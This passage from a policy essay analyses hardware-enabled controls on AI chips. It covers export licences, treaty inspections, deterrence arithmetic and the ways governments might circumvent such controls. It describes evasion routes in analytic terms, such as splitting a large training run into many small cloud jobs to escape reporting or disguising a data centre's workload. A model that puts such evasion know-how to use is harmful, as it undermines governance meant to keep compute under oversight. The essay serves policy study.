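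The benefit is the least certain figure. A government that thought its security depended on the chips might value each unlocked chip at far more than $20,000. If it valued each at about $32,000, roughly the assumed price of a new chip, it would circumvent the restrictions in all three cases. Ansari's claim therefore holds for a government with a modest economic motive, but not for one that believes it is in a race for military dominance.

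### When a state never agreed to the control

A supplier country could make a control a condition of an export licence. The buyer's government might then order a laboratory to remove the control. A foreign prosecutor could charge the engineers, but they could avoid arrest by staying in their own country, as accused military hackers have done.

A state's own law might protect engineers who circumvent chip restrictions on its behalf. China's intelligence law could do so, as could section 1201's exception for American intelligence work. An engineer who obeyed a foreign licence condition and refused their government's order might be punished.

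The supplier would also struggle to detect the circumvention. A data centre that stopped collecting licences but still drew a lot of power would look suspicious. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre's heat, but that power use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The owner could say that the restricted chips were in storage and that other machines were running.

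Imposed controls can still be useful because they stop honest customers from drifting into forbidden uses and make smuggled chips less valuable to buyers without a laboratory. They mainly delay a capable government until it finds a way to break them that works on many chips.

### When a state has agreed to the control

A treaty can give other governments the right to inspect a state's AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of AI chips and random inspections to check that each one is still in place and intact. Chips would log when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain those periods. Owners would send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so they could not claim that a diverted chip had broken.

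Random inspections are good at detecting large-scale tampering. Suppose a government has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors choose 300 at random and always recognise tampering, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is still 78%. But if the government has altered just ten chips, even perfect inspectors have only a 3% chance of finding one. Missing ten chips might not matter for a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but opening a single chip could be enough to steal a valuable AI model.

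A government might also report some chips missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew those chips' licences, which would reassure other countries if the loss was genuine. Refusing would not help if the government had already learned to run the chips without licences.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a treaty would probably be more stable if it used chip controls only to verify what chips are doing, and not also to enforce rules automatically. This assumes that verification alone would address the dangers that led to the treaty. With automatic enforcement, a government couldn't simply decide to ignore the rules. But if one government secretly found a way to unlock its chips, it could race ahead while everyone else's chips still enforced the treaty. Under a verification-only treaty, the others could respond as soon as they detected the cheating.

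They also estimate when two rival powers would keep to an agreement. In their model, the power that defects first has at most a 75% chance of winning a race for dominance, and winning is worth about one and a half times as much as the existing balance. They find that a 10% chance of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A rough check gives a similar answer. If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is about the same as staying.

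That is almost a tie, so small shifts in what leaders believe would change the result. In the model, the other side retaliates mainly by abandoning the agreement too. This threat is more believable than a sanctions vote because it needs nobody else's permission. Fear of a similar response probably helped keep Russia and the United States near New START's limits. But abandoning an agreement is a drastic response to a few suspicious chips.

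### The legal levers that remain

Duties on manufacturers can make each break less useful. A law could require a separate key for every chip, forbid secrets shared between chips and make several organisations share control of the key that signs licences. It could also require independent testing. Aarne and Petrie expect companies rushing out new chips to compromise on security, and they propose giving researchers randomly selected devices to attack. Any anti-circumvention law for chips would need a clear exemption for this testing, because section 1201 has discouraged researchers.

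**Duties on cloud companies** could help when a foreign government rents chips in another country, but not when it already owns them. The government's technicians can't open rented chips, and the company can close the account. The company could also check customers' identities and look for signs of AI training. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Customers can also divide a job between several companies. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which a training run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations is split into 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup>, each small enough to escape notice. Reporting rules would therefore work better if cloud companies could compare records.

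**Denying repairs, updates and new chips** punishes a government without arresting anyone. Large clusters need regular attention. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that stopped 466 times in 54 days, with hardware problems causing 78% of the unexpected stops. These figures don't show how many chips were beyond repair, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly an isolated data centre would decline. The effect of losing access to new chips is easier to judge. Petrie and Aarne also cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI work about three to four years after its successor appears.

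A supplier can threaten to ban future exports only if it is still supplying something. Each export ban therefore weakens the threat of further bans, and a country that wants to protect a control may have to keep selling to the state it distrusts.

Inspection rights are useful only if they cover the places where tampering would happen, including military sites. They may need to cover factories too, since a government that helps make the chips could weaken them in advance. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would give a 63% chance of catching at least one.

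**Responses agreed in advance** could reduce the delays that followed tampering in North Korea and Iran. Expiring licences help because the chips stop working unless somebody renews the licence, whereas sanctions usually start only when governments agree. The treaty would have to settle who can renew a licence. If any one of several powers could do so, a cheating government's ally could keep the chips running, much as an ally's veto can block sanctions. If all of them had to approve, any one could shut down a rival's data centres over an unrelated dispute. Requiring a majority would reduce both dangers, but smaller countries might not trust the powers that vote. Under any of these rules, expiry would affect only the chips that the government had not yet unlocked.

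### Why the threats might fail

Governments can make their own chips. Ansari points out that the approach depends on a few companies and countries controlling advanced manufacturing, and suggests that this control could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. He estimates that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely, so work that started in 2026 might finish just as that control ended. Strict controls may also end it sooner by giving the other country more reason to develop substitutes. In the table's treaty case, if domestic chips reduced the loss from punishment from $5 billion to $1.5 billion, the government would circumvent the restrictions.

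Foreign customers may also stop trusting the supplier. A real off-switch would make accusations like China's against Nvidia much harder to dismiss. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state could misuse flexHEG to sabotage another country's AI chips by stopping them or introducing subtle errors. They suggest publishing the design, scanning randomly chosen chips and combining guarantee processors from different manufacturers. These measures might reassure a country that had helped to write the rules. They would do less for a customer whose licences still came from a foreign government, because that customer objects to the government's control over the switch.

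Finally, governments may be unwilling to carry out the response because of the harm to their own side. Refusing to replace 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost the supplier $3 billion in sales, and the other government might retaliate, as China did with rare earths. In the treaty case, the 60% chance of punishment could combine an 80% chance of detection with a 75% chance that governments then respond. If the chance of a response fell to 40%, the overall chance would be 32%, and the $5 billion threat would no longer deter. A $3 billion penalty that governments were 95% likely to impose would still deter. Negotiators may therefore get better results from a smaller punishment that their governments are willing to impose.
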